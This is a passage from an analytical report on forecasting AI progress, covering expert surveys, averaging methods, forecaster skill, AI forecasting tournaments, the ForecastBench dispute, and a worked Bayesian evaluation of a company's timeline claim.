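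Surveys include people whom journalists never call, so they remove the last step of selection but not the one before it. Researchers' dates for mathematics look much too late, whereas we would expect them to be somewhat too early if selection and money were the main problem today. Company leaders, who have the strongest financial motive, have recently come closer than most. Selection helps explain why groups differ, and probably explains part of the early optimism, but something else must have caused the recent late errors.

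### Expecting the future to resemble the past

Astral Codex Ten suggests that one cause of missed dates is the usual method of good forecasters, who start from how often something has happened before and then adjust a little for present circumstances. This method works well in most fields but may work badly in AI, where simply assuming that growth will continue has often done better.

When a forecaster underestimates growth, the error gets larger the further ahead the forecast goes. Suppose a measure of AI ability has risen from 2 to 4 to 8 in successive years. A cautious forecaster expects it to keep rising by 4 a year, as it did last time. If it keeps doubling instead, it will reach 16 next year, when the forecaster expected 12, and 64 after three years, when the forecaster expected 20.

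Metaculus instructs its forecasting programs to give extra weight to the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time." Astral Codex Ten says that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. If OpenAI's September claim holds up, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.90.

Some of the forecasting researchers whom Astral Codex Ten interviewed don't think the method is at fault. They pointed out that events with a 5% chance do happen, and that AI abilities rise and fall together. In their view, the forecasts of 2022 to 2026 that gave dates too late count as one large miss, and there is no reason to expect another. The habit of expecting small changes also can't explain the errors of Simon and Dostert, who expected very large changes, so no single cause explains the misses in both periods.

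### HLMI in 2042, but all occupations in 2098

Some of the error comes from the questions. In the survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024, the median date for HLMI was 2042. Portfolio reports that the same survey gave 2098 as the date when machines could do every occupation. The definitions, which Adamczewski reproduces from the previous round, are very similar:

- **HLMI** exists when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers.
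- **Full automation of labour** exists when, for every *occupation*, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

In both cases, researchers taking the survey were told to think about "feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

An occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task, they can do everything a surgeon or a shop assistant does, so the date for occupations should be about the same as the date for HLMI, or earlier. The answers have been the other way round, by decades:

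| Round | HLMI | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The survey's wording rules out slow adoption by employers as the reason occupations take longer to automate. Sarma and colleagues misread the question when they wrote that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, and some respondents may have made the same mistake.

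The questions also differed in other ways. Before giving a date for all occupations, researchers gave dates for particular ones, including truck driver and surgeon. This may have reminded them of awkward parts of jobs that are easy to overlook when reading "every task". Only the HLMI question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers don't know why the gap is so large.

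It was already there in the raw answers, before any statistical processing. These are the median answers from 2023:

| | HLMI | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

The HLMI column also shows the usual gap between people asked for a year (20 years away) and people asked for a probability (40 years away). So researchers' median date for roughly the same event can be 20, 40 or 70 years away, depending on the question. Adamczewski mentions the view that experts may have no stable opinion for a survey to find, rather than disagreeing with each other.

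Readers mostly hear about the earlier date, the one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Of twenty works examined that cited the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for HLMI or for the automation of all occupations. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

Even careful researchers can misdescribe forecasts when they summarize them. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the first report presented as a probability. According to a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected this after criticism. A predicted share is quite different from a probability. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero.

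### How averaging moves the headline date

Adamczewski redid both the curve-fitting and the averaging for the 2023 survey.

The fitted curves matched some people's answers poorly. Each person had given three points, and the standard type of curve can match only two of them exactly. One researcher had put the chance of an event within 150 years at 90%, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But the combined result barely changed when Adamczewski used curves that passed through all three points.

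The choice of average matters more. Suppose five experts put the chance of HLMI by 2045 at 1%, 5%, 10%, 70% and 90%. The mean is about 35% and the median is 10%. AI Impacts takes the mean probability for each year, which gives a few confident people a lot of influence. Averaging the years instead doesn't work, because a few enormous answers pushed the mean time until a 50% chance of full automation to 784,000 years.

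Another method, the geometric mean of the odds, gives extreme answers more weight. For forecasts of 1% and 10% it gives 3.2%, and for 0.1% and 10% it gives 1.0%, whereas the ordinary mean is about 5% in both cases. But many researchers answered 0% or 100%, and a single such answer makes the overall result 0% or 100%.

Adamczewski chose the median, while saying he had very little confidence that it was better than the mean. He also pooled the two questions, on the grounds that they ask about the same thing:

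| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

An analyst can therefore report 2047, 2073 or 2110 from the same set of answers without making a mistake. (His reconstruction gives 2110 for occupations, while Grace and colleagues give 2116.) Pooling is a reasonable way to get a single figure, but averaging two answers that can't both be right doesn't make the result more likely to be true.

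He would prefer people to quote two dates, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Even these dates don't show how much the experts differ, since the middle half of their estimates for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%.

### Knowing a field and forecasting it

Someone can be very good at research and poor at forecasting. Researchers learn which methods work and why, while forecasters need to know how often things of a given kind happen, how much weight to give new evidence, and how confident to be.

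The best-known evidence is Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He found that they hardly beat non-experts, and that how they thought mattered more than what they knew. He borrowed the name "hedgehogs" for experts who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes" for those who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes forecast better, and hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own fields, apparently because knowing more helped them find more reasons to believe what they already thought.

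Tetlock and Barbara Mellers later ran a team in a forecasting tournament for the American intelligence agencies, and found that some people without specialist knowledge were consistently good at forecasting. A 2015 paper by Mellers and her colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could tell what would and would not happen 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

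Forecasters developed that skill on questions such as whether a leader will lose office by June. Such questions usually have many past cases to count, the most likely answer is often that nothing changes, and the forecaster can update every week. A question about the first machine to do something has few past cases, and the relevant quantity may be doubling every few months. Superforecasters' Olympiad forecasts missed by more than those of specialists, which suggests that part of the skill does not transfer to this kind of question.

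Tetlock's hedgehogs also have an unusual advantage in AI. He found that forecasting from a single big idea was unreliable in politics, but people who held to the idea that more computing power will keep producing better models have forecast recent benchmarks well. A few years of results aren't enough to tell whether they understood the field better or had the right idea for one particular decade.

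### What the remedies can and cannot fix

Stating what would settle the question makes a forecast scorable, but it does not make the date more accurate. HLMI has a fairly exact definition, yet researchers' answers still varied by decades depending on how the question was worded. The main benefit is that nobody can change the criteria afterwards. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forum post with ten predictions, shows how much detail this takes. It predicted that an AI would play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old, and the author had to specify that the AI could have no special training and no more outside help than a named earlier system.

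**Asking for a distribution** instead of one date shows how unsure a forecaster is and exposes contradictions like the one between 20 and 40 years. But it doesn't remove a bias that forecasters share. For example, even the students' worst-case estimates were too early.

**Splitting a forecast into parts** works when people know more about the parts than about the whole. It also lets others find mistakes later, as they did with the estimate of algorithmic progress in Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model. But it can make dates too late, because people who list many steps often forget that success at the early ones makes the later ones easier. Suppose a goal requires six steps and a forecaster gives each a 70% chance. Multiplying these gives a 12% chance of reaching the goal. If success at the first step makes each later step 90% likely, the correct chance is 41% (0.7 × 0.9⁵).

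**Combining forecasts** helps when some are too early and others too late. Suppose three people forecast 2030, 2040 and 2065, which average 2045. If the event happens in 2050, they are wrong by 15 years on average, but their combined forecast is wrong by only 5. If it happens in 2028, all three are too late, and the combined forecast is wrong by 17 years, the same as their average error. Averaging therefore does little to correct errors that everyone shares, and the recent forecasts that were too late seem to have had this kind of error.

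A group's forecast also depends on who is in the group. In a tournament for forecasting programs in spring 2026, Metaculus found that teams of two to ten good programs did somewhat better than the best one alone, but adding dozens of weaker ones made the combined forecast clearly worse.

**Keeping score** gives forecasters the feedback they lack, and *Hurtling through 2026* does this in a way anyone could copy. In each of five areas, it predicts an easier task with an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year and a harder one with a 20% chance. If those probabilities are well calibrated, about five of the ten predictions should come true. Far more than five would suggest that the forecasts are too late, and far fewer would suggest that they are too early.

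Ten predictions are not many, however. If they are independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will get between three and seven right about 96% of the time, so only an extreme result is strong evidence of poor calibration. AI predictions tend to succeed or fail together, which widens the range further. Keeping score is also slow for the forecasts people care about most. Someone can learn within a year that their benchmark forecasts are too low, but they will have to wait until 2042 to learn much about how good a median date of 2042 was.

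### AI systems that forecast

AI systems might help by making far more forecasts than people can, and their skill has improved quickly. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that they could overtake its ordinary users by April and its "Pros", a small group with excellent records, by mid-2027.

In its tournaments, a team of the best programs and a team of ten Pros answer the same questions. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros did better:

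| Tournament | Programs' score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Anyone who had extended the first four results would have expected the programs to stay well behind. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer the difference was far too small to distinguish from chance. This does not show that the teams are equal. The spring result came from 99 questions, and its margin of error ran from −4.9 to 2.4. Nine of the ten Pros also beat every individual program in spring, and four did so in summer.

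AI systems appear to do better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. In September 2026, they came first, second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the AI companies involved, compares such results to exhibition matches. Rankings in the cup depend heavily on who else takes part. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that one of Metaculus's own simpler programs came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring cup, in the top 3%. It also came 33rd among the 54 people who had answered most of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

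Trading profits need similar care. One developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and among a very large number of traders, some would have done extremely well by luck.

### The dispute over ForecastBench

ForecastBench is a forecasting test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. The best system was from a company called Cassi AI. The institute warned that its superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so comparing them with newer systems requires a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable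 with time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that those superforecasters had worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers, although much of their usual success comes from discussion and updating. Good Judgment has a stake because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. *Not So Fast* also pointed out that forecasters on ForecastBench can see the market price. One model's answers correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw.

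A pseudonymous writer, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what copying the price would score. The index below is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better:

| Forecaster, on market questions | Index |
|---|---|
| Answering 50% every time | 50 |
| Standard AI models that can't see the price | 51.5 |
| Standard AI models that can see it | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, July 2024 | 75.6 |
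| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Standard models did hardly better than a coin toss without the market price, and when they were given it, they improved but still scored worse than if they had copied it. About three-quarters of the leaderboard entries scored no higher than copying the price would have. Cassi's system and the superforecasters do seem to have improved on the price, though the superforecasters could also see it and their score is based on only 57 questions.

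The best AI forecasters probably match very good human ones on questions that resolve within months. There is almost no evidence on long-range questions. Metaculus's spring questions all resolved by May, and the one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts that Astral Codex Ten cites covered forecasts made by people. According to the blog, AI systems have also been worse at conditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another, and they underestimate AI progress, as people do. When the blog's author asked whether telling a system to assume a fast timeline would help, experts at the Forecasting Research Institute said it would just raise its estimates on every AI question without working out what follows.

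AI offers one way to test long-range forecasts without waiting years for the outcome. Developers can give a system only the information available on some past date and ask it to forecast events that have since happened. If someone trained a model only on text from before 2000, they could score its 25-year forecasts today, but they would have to be sure that no later information had leaked into the training data.

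### "This result means the goal is three years away"

Suppose a company announces that its new model scored 50% on a test of planning biology experiments, up from 35% for the best model a year earlier. The head of the company says this result means that an AI that can run a biology laboratory unaided is three years away.

The three-year forecast seems to assume steady progress, since the score rose by 15 points and 50 remain. But the test only compares written plans with reference answers, and nobody carried out an experiment. The new model could also search the web, while the old one couldn't. With web search, the old model scores 41%, so the comparable gain is 9 points.

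On the S-shaped curve relating ability to score, ability is the natural logarithm of score ÷ (100 − score). Going from 41% to 50% in a year is a gain of 0.36. Going from 50% to 90% requires a further gain of 2.2. At the same yearly rate, that would take six years, and going from 50% to 99% would take nearly thirteen, so the three-year date was too early even for a high score on the test.

Estimating how wrong a forecast might be takes a series of results, because two scores give only one yearly change. Suppose older tests of the same kind supply six yearly changes, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Farmer and Lafond's formula then gives an expected gain of 1.5 over three years, with a standard error of about 1.1. The chance of reaching 90% on the test within three years is therefore about one in four. Most recent benchmark forecasts have predicted dates that were too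 late, so it would be reasonable to raise the estimate to one in three.

The relevant base rate is how often a system moves from a test to the real job by the predicted date. This report covers three such predictions, about radiology, driverless cars and Watson, and none came true on time. With no successes in three tries, Laplace's rule gives the next prediction a 20% chance. Those cases are famous partly because they failed, so 20% is probably too low for dated forecasts in general. Fye and colleagues found that 38% to 39% of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead came close to their date, but most of those forecasts predicted something easier than an unaided laboratory.

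The head of the company has no scored forecasting record and is raising money. Suppose a forecaster with good scores on 200 benchmark questions gives the model a 40% chance of reaching 90% on the test within three years. Her estimate is worth using in place of one in three. But neither she nor anyone else has a scored record of forecasting whether AI can run a laboratory. If a model that reaches 90% has a 30% chance of also being able to run a laboratory by then, the chance of both is 12%.

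That is lower than the base rate, and the 30% is little more than a guess. About 15% would be a fair compromise, with most of the remaining probability spread over the following decades and some left for the possibility that it never happens. This estimate is far below what the announcement implies but still takes the claim seriously, and a better result could change it quickly. Suppose the company names five outside laboratories in advance, and the system runs simple experiments in all of them without help. If that result is six times as likely when the three-year date is right as when it is wrong, Bayes' rule raises the 15% to 51%.
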